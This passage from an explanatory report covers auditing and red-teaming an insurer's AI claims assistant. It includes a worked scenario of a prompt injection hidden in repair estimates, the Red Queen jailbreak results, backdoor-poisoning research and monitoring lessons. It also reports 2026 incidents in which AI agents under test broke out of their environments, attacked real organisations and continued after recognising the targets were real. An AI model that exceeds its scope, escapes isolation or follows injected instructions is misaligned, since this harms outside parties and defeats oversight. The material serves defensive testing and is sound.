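Records show what the insurer intended, so the auditor also tests whether the controls work. If the settings show a payment limit of £200, the auditor can request £201 in a test copy of the system and see whether the payment service refuses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes a flaw that only a test of this sort would expose, because the list of user roles would have looked correct. The flaw was in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's applications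 to language models, holds the keys and sets each user's permissions. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that a missing check let users with limited roles change the gateway's settings, which could lead to a full takeover.

Controls that people carry out need testing over a longer period, since staff may follow a rule in June and forget it in August. Suppose managers must approve every new access right, and they skipped 5% of several hundred approvals last year. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains no skipped approval is:

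0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28, or 28%

If approval was skipped in 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 cases would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A clean sample of that size is therefore fair evidence that skipped approvals are uncommon, but it can't establish that there are none, and a single skipped approval may be enough for an intruder.

For each failure, the auditor writes a finding that gives the criterion, the evidence, the likely harm and a severity rating. The insurer assigns someone to fix it by a set date, and the auditor then repeats the test. Companies often leave findings unresolved. Cobalt's customers had resolved only 38.4% of the serious findings from tests of AI and language-model systems in 2026. That was the lowest rate for any kind of system Cobalt tracks, although it had nearly doubled in a year. Help Net Security gives three reasons: few staff understand both security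 and AI, some flaws lie in a model that only its vendor can change, and most AI projects are too new to have settled procedures.

### Four kinds of audit

An architecture review examines the design. The reviewer follows data and permissions through the system's diagrams, and may check them against the 78 risks that McGraw and colleagues identified. In the claims assistant, the reviewer should notice the administrator's account that can defeat three layers at once. No line of code is wrong, so someone reading the code could easily miss the problem. But an architecture review can't show that the engineers built what the diagrams depict.

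For that, the insurer needs a code and configuration audit, in which specialists read the source code, run analysis tools over it and inspect the settings of the live system. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits published an audit of YOLOv7, a widely used codebase for detecting objects in images. Its engineers combined manual reading with static analysis, which searches a program for suspicious patterns without running it. They reported 11 vulnerabilities, some of which could let an attacker run code on the machine that used the software. In narrower work on LiteLLM, Check Point found two problems, the missing permission check and a way to redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose the keys for a company's AI providers. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. The number of findings also depends on how much code the auditors read and how long they spent on it, so these counts don't show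 that YOLOv7 was less secure than LiteLLM.

A supply-chain and data-provenance audit traces where the components, weights and training data came from. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion article, describes a typical production system built from about 50 open-source projects, with around 5,000 direct dependencies and some 12,000 indirect ones. Nobody can read all of that code, so auditors concentrate on the packages that handle credentials or load files from outside. Hinton's *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers released a compromised version of LiteLLM, which stayed available for 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, installed it and later reported a breach. An annual audit could hardly have prevented that, but with dated installation records the insurer could check within minutes whether it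 had downloaded the same file.

An auditor can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result matches the published program exactly, but this check is unreliable for model weights. Business Today points out that training the same model twice generally gives different weights, so a mismatch is no evidence of tampering. An auditor can't detect a backdoor from a valid signature or file fingerprint either. For the photo classifier, training records are more informative. If they list the garage behind each claim, an auditor can find the dozens of photographs from one garage and notice the sticker on all of them.

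An audit of the security process checks whether staff routinely learn of new vulnerabilities, fix them within the insurer's own deadlines, review changes to the model and rehearse their response to incidents. A useful exercise is to choose five weaknesses found in last year's attack test and follow each through emails, tickets and code changes to see whether it was fixed.

### Findings that audits and attack tests miss

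Suppose a contractor who left the insurer in March can still edit the table of verified payees. An auditor would catch this by comparing the access list with staff records. Testers who attack through emails and attachments would probably miss it, because their attacks don't involve the contractor's account, and the account looks normal until someone misuses it.

A control can also pass an audit and still fail to stop an attack. For example, one rule requires a member of staff to verify each new payee. An auditor samples 60 accounts and finds a named employee's approval for every one. A tester then hides text in a repair estimate that gets the assistant to write "account confirmed by telephone" in the claim file. A busy claims handler trusts the note and approves the account, so the garage is paid even though the control operated exactly as the criterion requires.

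### AVISE and repeatable tests

Auditors can use attack tests as evidence, but two testers who improvise their prompts may reach different verdicts on the same model. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an open-source framework that makes such tests easier to repeat. Each test loads a fixed configuration, sends its attacks, grades the replies and produces a report with the settings, conversations and verdicts. Another auditor can run the same test or check the grades. Because a model's replies vary, users can choose how many times to repeat each test.

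The researchers demonstrate the framework with a jailbreak called the Red Queen attack, in which the user pretends to want to prevent a crime. In one case, a user posing as a teacher claims to worry that students are making fake passports and, over several messages, leads the model towards explaining how they would do it. The researchers selected 25 such scripts from earlier work, covering six kinds of crime, and tried them on nine openly available models.

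A fixed script easily goes wrong because the model's reply may make the next message irrelevant. The researchers therefore added a small language model to rewrite each later message to fit the conversation. The same small model, with different instructions, graded the final replies. By its grades, the attack succeeded in 8% of cases against Qwen 3.5 and 84% against Ministral 3, with the other seven models in between.

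The researchers also read the conversations themselves and judged that 108 of 225 attacks succeeded with the rewriting model and 19 of 225 with the fixed scripts. Five of the 25 scripts concerned insurance fraud, and the case-by-case results show that 24 of the 45 attempts using these scripts succeeded with rewriting. An auditor who used only the fixed scripts could have repeated the test precisely and still wrongly concluded that these models resist this kind of attack well.

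The automatic grader agreed with the human readers on 92% of conversations with rewriting and 79% without. In the fixed-script test, it flagged 60 conversations, of which 44 were harmless. It reported 13 failures in 25 cases for Nemotron 3 Nano. The human readers confirmed one of these and found another that the grader had missed, so the failure rate was 8% rather than the 52% the grader reported. Even the better grader put the two strongest models in the wrong order, giving Qwen 3.5 a failure rate of 8% and Nemotron 3 Super 12%, while the human readers found the reverse. With 25 cases, one changed verdict moves the rate by four percentage points, and the framework's report recommends at least 100 runs.

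The demonstration covers models without safeguard classifiers or tools, and includes no prompt injection. The insurer would have to add tests for hidden text in estimates, which the framework allows, and decide what failure rate is acceptable. Lempinen and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging whether an AI system is secure enough, and offer their tests as an aid to human evaluators.

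### The Black Kite survey

On 10 November 2026 Black Kite (2026), which sells security ratings of companies' suppliers, published a survey of 18,160 AI suppliers. It reported that 34.2% of them, about 6,200 companies, had at least one critical unpatched vulnerability, and that 9.8% had a flaw in the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Most of the suppliers are small, and nearly half of those with a recorded headcount employ ten people or fewer.

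Black Kite scanned these companies from the internet, without access to their internal systems. It identified the software version on each visible system and flagged any critical flaws known to affect that version. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's research chief, calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". Hinton reports that Black Kite did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws behind the 34.2% figure. A supplier may also have installed a fix without changing the version number, which an outside scan can't detect.

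An earlier Black Kite report graded the confidence of such matches. A "Very High" grade required direct evidence that the supplier was using a vulnerable version. A "Medium" grade required only that the supplier used the product and that some versions of it were vulnerable.

Black Kite checked one flaw, Rapid Reset, more thoroughly. It lets an attacker take a website offline, but only if the server has a feature called HTTP/2 switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to be exposed. Black Kite then tested for HTTP/2 and confirmed that 963 were. At another 1,059, the feature was switched off on every system it checked. It couldn't verify the remaining 880, which sat behind content delivery networks, outside services that relay a website's traffic. So 48% of the companies it could check were exposed. The published figures count only the confirmed cases, which still make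 up 54% of the companies with a KEV flaw. Without Rapid Reset, the KEV share falls from 9.8% to 5.5%.

This evidence doesn't justify halving the 34.2%, because Rapid Reset depends on an optional feature and Dikbiyik describes it as a stricter case than the rest. Hinton reports no similar test of the other flaws, so nobody outside Black Kite can tell how many of the flags for those flaws are false. The scan also misses real weaknesses. A scan of the insurer could check the public website and mail server, but not the inference server, the training data, the assistant's permissions or the payment limit. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 34.2%.

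Black Kite sells the continuous supplier monitoring that its report recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Dikbiyik told Hinton that several cyber insurers use the company's data when deciding whom to cover, and that some require a minimum score. A supplier that patched its software without changing the version number could still be flagged for the flaw and refused cover.

*Most AI cloud vulnerabilities remain unpatched, Orca says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, examined production systems from the inside at more than 1,200 organisations. About 81% of those running AI packages had at least one known vulnerability, up from 62% in Orca's earlier report. This is higher than Black Kite's figure, but it covers flaws of any severity at a different group of companies, so it doesn't establish how many Black Kite missed. Help Net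 Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) takes its headline from the same research. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether Orca kept counting alerts after companies had fixed the problem. If it didn't, nearly all the remaining alerts would be for unpatched flaws by definition.

### Who has to be audited

Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent third party each year to check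 their compliance.

The auditor's main reference is a safety framework that each developer must write and publish. It must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, responds to serious incidents and protects unreleased model weights from theft or alteration. Developers must publish redacted summaries of the audits and send the full reports to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

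The law firm finds no equivalent of the annual audit in California or New York law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's version required a single independent audit when a developer became large enough to qualify. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make auditors easier to vet, but it would not by itself require developers to hire one.

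The European Union's AI Act combines self-assessment with official powers to investigate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, though most makers of these systems will be able to assess their own compliance. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and protect those models against intruders. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. The Commission can use this power when it sees a need, but there is no fixed yearly audit.

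The insurer probably falls outside all these duties. It tuned an existing model and did not train one at anything like the scale the Illinois rules cover, and the EU's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, not car-damage claims. The insurer may still benefit from the duties as a customer. National Law Review predicts that the Illinois rules will change supplier contracts, so the insurer could ask the developer of its base model for the published audit summary. That summary would help with the supply-chain audit, but it wouldn't cover the insurer's own prompts, permissions or payment limits.

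### Whether audits reward paperwork

TechNet, an American technology-industry group, objected during the Illinois debate that the bill would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News reports. Subjective criteria encourage paperwork, because an auditor who can't measure whether a risk assessment is adequate can at least confirm that one exists. The Illinois law also lets developers write the framework that auditors hold them to, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to comply than one that sets itself strict, testable rules. Even a conscientious audit can focus on the wrong thing, as the payee approvals show. Audits also take up the time of the same few people who could be fixing weaknesses, and Cobalt's figures suggest that they are already in short supply.

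Without an independent audit, customers and regulators must rely on the developer's own account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes earlier laws in California, New York and the EU as depending largely on documents that developers write about themselves. A developer can describe a control honestly and still be wrong about it, as LiteLLM's users were about their restricted accounts. Independent evidence can also clear a company. Black Kite's direct test removed the Rapid Reset flag from 1,059 suppliers whose version numbers had made them look vulnerable.

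The objection is therefore strong against audits that stop at documents, and much weaker against those that test controls directly. How far the Illinois audits go will depend on how much access auditors get and whether they use it to run tests. Cobalt's and Black Kite's figures don't compare breaches at audited and unaudited companies, so they can't be used to establish how much harm audits prevent. The insurer can at least make the quality of its own audit visible by having the auditor state whether each conclusion rests on a document, an interview, a sample or a direct test. If 40 of 50 conclusions rest on documents alone, the board will know how little the auditor has tested, even if the overall verdict is favourable.

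## Designing test scenarios that imitate real attacks

An auditor who requests £201 from the payment service tests one control, the payment limit. A dishonest garage would stay below that limit and look for a way around the other controls. An attack scenario is a planned test that follows a realistic attacker, such as this garage, from entry point to goal, so it can also reveal gaps between the controls.

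### The design procedure

The designer first identifies the asset to protect. An attacker could use the claims assistant to steal money, medical records or a copy of its fraud classifier, and each theft needs a different test.

The scenario next needs a plausible attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends profiling specific attackers, using reports of real attacks and the system's own logs, and updating the profiles as new evidence arrives. Red teaming takes skilled people a long time, so a team has to concentrate on the attacks that people are likely to try. The paper cites a complaint that research on jailbreaks often ignores easier ways to get the same text, such as a web search. An insurer has better material than most organisations, because its fraud investigators already know how garages inflate estimates and get paid.

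The entry point is where the attacker first interacts with the system. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter on threat modelling, suggests labelling each zone of the system diagram with a level of trust. User input gets low trust, the interface that receives it medium, and the databases and models behind it high. Such a diagram would expose a weakness in the claims assistant, whose retrieval store sits among the trusted databases but contains letters and estimates that strangers wrote.

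The designer then decides what the attacker knows and has access to at the start. The garage can read the insurer's published claims procedure and the assistant's replies, and it can send emails. If the testers also have the filter rules, they may take an hour to find a gap that the garage would need months to find, and the result will be little evidence of what the garage could do.

The budget covers time, money, skill and the number of attempts, and it should match what the attacker stands to gain. *AI Threats* describes a criminal network that ran a fake hotel with room service and broke into guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. Almost a year after a mining company's chief executive travelled there, the criminals used the executive's email account to order the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. A garage that can take at most £2,000 a day wouldn't gain enough to justify setting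 up a hotel, but it might buy a stolen password to a customer's mailbox, so a generous budget could allow the testers one.

Once these limits are set, the designer writes the chain of steps, each producing something the next one needs. The success criterion should be an event that anyone can check, such as an entry in the payment ledger. Tests by Lempinen and colleagues showed that an automatic grader is less reliable.

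The designer also lists in advance the signals that defenders should see at each step. After a test, testers can easily find a log entry that looks like a warning, but the entry didn't protect the system if nobody expected it or acted on it.

The last part of a scenario is the stopping rule. The test ends when the attacker reaches the goal or uses up the budget, and it ends immediately if anything affects a person or system outside the agreed scope. The rule has to name someone who can stop the test without asking for approval.

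### Where realistic steps come from

MITRE, which leads the CVE scheme, also publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attacks on AI. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups attackers' actions under tactics, the purposes they serve. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the ways of achieving that purpose, with case studies of real attacks. *AI Threats* lists 15 tactics, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (taking data out) and impact.

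A designer can go through the tactics one at a time and ask whether this attacker needs each one and, if so, how they would carry it out. For the garage, reconnaissance means sending ordinary enquiries to see how the assistant replies. Initial access is the emailed estimate, and impact is the payment. Going through the full list also helps a designer notice steps they might forget, such as persistence, which means keeping a hold on a system over time. Even an attacker who only sends emails can achieve this if the assistant writes a false note in a claim file and the retrieval store indexes it, because the note can then influence replies for months.

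ATLAS has limits as a source of test scenarios. *AI Threats* recommends it for systems that aren't agents, but finds that people without a security background struggle to match its tactics to the parts of an AI system, so the paper regroups the tactics by location into data, model, supply chain, infrastructure, outputs, and operators. The insurer would have to pay particular attention to the steps that run through the assistant's tools. A list of tactics also doesn't show which chain of steps is likely.

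Incident records help designers imitate real attacks if they contain enough detail. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary. It states that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026 because of misconfigured test environments. A designer can learn from the entry that test environments are a plausible weak point, but not how the intrusions worked.

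According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one model found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which named a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure. The insurer could turn this into a supply-chain scenario by checking whether its own installation guides name any package that an outsider could register.

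Incident records cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's report, the two that the company had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusion themselves. A designer who relies on published incidents will therefore tend to test for attacks that are easier to detect.

### A worked scenario: the emailed estimate

The following plan imitates a garage owner who emails a doctored repair estimate to the claims address. The asset is the insurer's money. The owner knows the published claims procedure, the number of one open claim and whatever the assistant's replies reveal, but knows nothing about its instructions or filters. One tester has ten working days to submit up to 40 documents, using a commercial language model to vary the wording. The attack succeeds if the payment service accepts a payment to the testers' account that no repair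 justifies.

The testers use a copy of the system, an invented claim and a payment service that moves no real money. The security manager can stop the test at any time, and must do so if a message or payment leaves the copy.

| Step | Layer that should act, and the signal expected | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team builds the copy | Asset inventory and supply-chain checks: every component matches its listed version | Number of components that differ from the live system |
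| 2. Testers send ordinary enquiries to learn how the assistant replies | Output checks: block replies that reveal internal rules, and log them | Rules revealed, out of ten listed beforehand |
| 3. Testers email estimates that contain a concealed instruction | Input checks: hold the document and record why | Documents held out of 40, and harmless estimates wrongly held out of another 40 |
| 4. The assistant reads the documents that got through | The model's trained resistance: ignore the instruction | Documents after which the assistant tries to follow it |
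| 5. The assistant tries to add the testers' account to the table of verified payees | Network and identity controls: refuse, because the assistant's credentials cannot edit the table, and log the refusal | Attempts refused |
| 6. The assistant writes a false note that a colleague has confirmed the account | Output checks: flag a confirmation that has no matching call record | False notes that reach the claim file |
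| 7. A claims handler reads the note and decides whether to approve the account | Limits on tools and payments: the handler must first ring the garage on a number already on file | Accounts approved, and calls made |
| 8. The assistant requests repeated payments of £180 | Limits on tools and payments: refuse any payment that takes the day's total above £2,000 | Money paid before the first refusal |
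| 9. The payments continue the next day | Monitoring: raise an alert about equal payments to one garage | Time and money between the first payment and the alert |
| 10. An analyst opens the alert | Incident response: suspend the payment tool, cancel the credentials and trace the affected claims | Time from alert to suspension, and share of affected claims found |

Suppose the input checks hold 25 of the 40 documents, and the assistant tries to follow the instruction in six of the other 15. All six attempts to edit the payee table fail because its credentials don't allow the change. It then writes six false notes. The output checks catch four, and the other two reach handlers, one of whom approves the account. The garage can now collect 11 payments on the first day, totalling £1,980.

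The step-by-step record shows that handlers approved one of the two notes they saw. The final result alone, one success from 40 documents, would omit this and suggest that the programme works fairly well. Two cases are too few to judge the handlers, so the testers should repeat that step separately, giving prepared notes to a dozen handlers. If the input checks had held all 40 documents, the test would have provided no evidence about the other layers, and the testers would need to test every later step in this way.

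### Testing the model and testing the system

The insurer could run a much cheaper test by giving the documents directly to the language model and counting how often it obeys their instructions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls this micro-level red teaming, which is meant to find the limits of a model's abilities, produce unusual cases and discover risks before deployment. The paper cites earlier interviews with practitioners that yielded 12 strategies and 35 techniques for it. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system and the organisation around it.

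Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming stops at the model and starts only after something has been built. They propose macro-level red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the insurer's red team might ask whether the assistant needs to issue payments at all. During design, it could ask whether handlers will come to trust the assistant's notes too much, which is the weakness in step 7. At retirement, it would look for customers' letters left in old backups.

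Results from each level should guide the tests at the other. If a model-level test shows that the model obeys instructions more often in one language, the insurer can write some of its estimates in that language. If handlers turn out to trust notes about telephone calls, the model-level tests should include requests to write such notes.

Testing a model alone can give very different results from testing the whole system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into outside systems. The company later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. A test of the model alone would greatly overstate the risk in that setting.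 Such a test can also understate risk, because an intruder could still steal the credentials of a model that never obeys hidden instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that safe components can interact to create an unsafe system, and that suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

Model-level tests still have advantages. The insurer can repeat them thousands of times, compare two versions of a model overnight and see exactly which input caused a failure. A full scenario takes weeks and may produce only a few cases at the later steps. The proposal by Majumdar and colleagues is purely conceptual and includes no trial showing that teams using it find more problems. Some of its questions, such as whether a company needs AI at all, have no success criterion, so they fit better into a design review than an attack scenario.

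### One discipline or two

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, and that the two groups of practitioners should merge. Its evidence includes a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But no AI paper reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. Publications are an imperfect guide to practice, since commercial red teams usually keep their reports confidential.

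The main argument for merging is that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest. The garage gets paid whether it exploits a flaw in the model, the payee table or a handler's habits. Cyber red teams also have decades of experience with written rules, shared tools and procedures for reporting flaws. As an example of what happens without these, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes researchers who found a way to extract training data from models and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

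Supporters of a separate discipline reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They argue that making a young field follow an older one's practices could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Some of the harms are also unfamiliar to security engineers. The insurer would need a psychologist more than a network specialist to test whether the assistant gives dangerous advice to a distressed accident victim.

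*From Firewalls to Frontiers* accepts that cyber teams would need such experts, but argues that security teams have absorbed new technologies before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices. They also already live with flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but they are less sure that its methods will transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting.

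A merged team is clearly better for the emailed estimate, because the attack passes through a document filter, a model, an access rule and a person. The case for separate teams is stronger when the harm is something the model says and no intruder or other component is involved. An organisation can put both kinds of specialist under one set of rules without settling whether merged or separate teams are better overall.

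### Choices that change how realistic a test is

Staff behave differently when they expect an attack. If the insurer announces the test, handlers will probably ring every garage, and step 7 will look stronger than it is. An unannounced test is more accurate but means deceiving employees, so someone senior should approve it and the report should not name anyone who was fooled. A common compromise is to tell staff that tests will take place during the year without giving dates.

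The insurer must also decide whether its analysts will work with the testers. If the analysts don't know about the test, it measures how quickly they detect and stop an attack. If they sit with the testers, an arrangement called purple teaming, they can see why an alert didn't go off and fix it the same afternoon, but that session can't be used to measure their response time. It makes sense to run the unannounced test first.

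Human testers are good at the steps that involve other people, such as judging which false note a tired handler would believe. Automated attackers can try thousands of wordings and repeat the test after every change. OpenAI has trained one for its own products. Automated attackers are less likely than people to notice that an action would cause real damage, and they may continue when a person would stop.

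A test on the live system involves real traffic, workloads and staff, but a mistake could lead the insurer to pay a criminal or block a genuine claim. Such mistakes do no harm on a test copy, but the copy can make detection look too easy, because forty doctored estimates will stand out if it receives no other email. The insurer can reduce this problem by replaying a day of old messages with the personal details replaced.

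Testers with inside knowledge find more weaknesses per week, but testing without it shows what an outsider could achieve. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest giving testers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time in the first rounds, then removing these advantages one by one. The point at which defenders begin to detect and block the attacks shows the minimum protection the system needs.

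### Government-led exercises against model tampering

Banerjee and Aarne designed these rounds for a much larger programme. They want the US government to fund exercises in which experts try to degrade leading AI companies' models or plant hidden behaviour in them that serves an attacker. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 military exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. The findings led to the creation of the organisation that became US Cyber Command.

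The programme would divide each attack between two teams. Intelligence-agency staff would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development software. Private firms such as Trail of Bits would assume that this had succeeded and try to corrupt the model. Banerjee and Aarne separate the tasks because few teams are expert in both, which is also a practical reason not to merge the two disciplines, at least against the most capable attackers. However, because neither team tests the whole chain, a defence that works between the break-in and the tampering could go unexamined.

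One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts. The results would be classified, though participating companies would receive anonymised lessons.

The private firms would attack replicas of the training system, because tampering with a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that a replica is realistic enough, or sure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. Later training may remove the planted behaviour, so testers can't judge an attack until they have fully trained a model. If the attack survives, the developer may have to restart training from the beginning.

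Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This finding makes the threat credible, but it doesn't establish whether a backdoor would survive all the later training of a much larger commercial model.

The insurer can test its own version of the problem with much less compute by retraining a copy of the photo classifier on claims that include the garage's stickered pictures, then checking whether the sticker lowers the fraud score. It can't run a comparable test on the pre-training of the language model it downloaded.

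### Permission and isolation

Without the insurer's permission, the testers in the worked scenario would be attempting fraud. Before they begin, cyber red teams and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement. These record the permission and set out the scope, the attackers to imitate, the forbidden actions and how to report findings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* adds that the owner should legally protect testers who act in good faith and let them publish flaws after a fixed delay. The insurer can give permission only for what it controls. Its bank, email provider and customers haven't agreed to an attack, so the plan uses an invented claim and a payment service that moves no money.

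People can read such rules and ask when something is unclear, but automated attackers need stronger limits. Three organisations found this in 2026 when AI agents under test acted against real outside systems.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular, the test machines could reach the internet. The prompt told the models they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

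OpenAI's test environment was closed except for one connection to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. OpenAI reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, used it to exchange messages and get online, and then compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts machine-learning models.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports that the activity began on 25 July and that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. So the agents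 may have been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

The first rule is to isolate the test with more than one barrier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own interface, and the keys for it stay outside the test environment. Testers must check this arrangement before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. OpenAI's version of the rule is that compromising one service must not be enough to reach the internet.

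The prompt should also state the scope accurately. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", over a claim that no access exists, because a false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Accurate wording can't replace isolation, however, since in all four runs against the real company the model eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By the end of August it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

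Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for solutions outside the permitted scope. OpenAI's figures support this. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

A monitor should follow each run as it happens and end the run if the agent leaves the agreed scope. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and OpenAI hadn't applied its existing monitors to the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what the agents had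 done.

Someone must then act on the alert. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

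These rules come from the companies' own accounts and are too new to have a track record. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution, to test whether a model stops or does something it isn't allowed to do.

The insurer should run a similar check before it uses an automated attacker on the claims assistant, and make sure that its invented garage doesn't share a name or web address with a real one. The rule about solvable tasks needs adjusting, because a well-defended assistant may leave the attacker no route to a payment, and the test is meant to find that out. The testers can first switch off the defences in the copy and confirm that the payment is possible. Then they can switch the defences back on, tell the automated attacker to stop and report when it finds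 no permitted route, and count that report as a valid result.

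## Measuring the results of attack tests

After a red-team test of the claims assistant, the testers usually reduce their log to an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions. Two teams can report very different rates for the same system if they count different things, allow different numbers of tries or judge success differently.

### Attempts, goals and users

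Suppose five testers attack an insurer's system, each making four attempts at each of ten goals, such as obtaining an unjustified payment or reading another customer's file. Six of the 200 attempts succeed. They achieve three of the ten goals and come from two of the five testers. The success rate is 3% per attempt, 30% per goal and 40% per tester. The insurer needs the rate per attempt to forecast losses from a known number of hostile emails. The rate per goal shows how many kinds of harm are possible, and the rate per tester gives some idea of how much skill an attack takes.

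Published comparisons often mix these units. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods on the same model. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each forbidden request with the first method, picked the most promising one and counted the request as a success if that response passed. They generated only one response per request with the second method. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so readers can't tell from the two figures which method is better.

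Chouldechova and colleagues recommend deciding before a test what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to have, and what conditions apply, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. The choice of goals alone can distort the attack success rate. One published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests includes ordinary questions about dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine gets a high attack success rate without clearly violating the policy.

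### The number of tries

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore:

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over 100.

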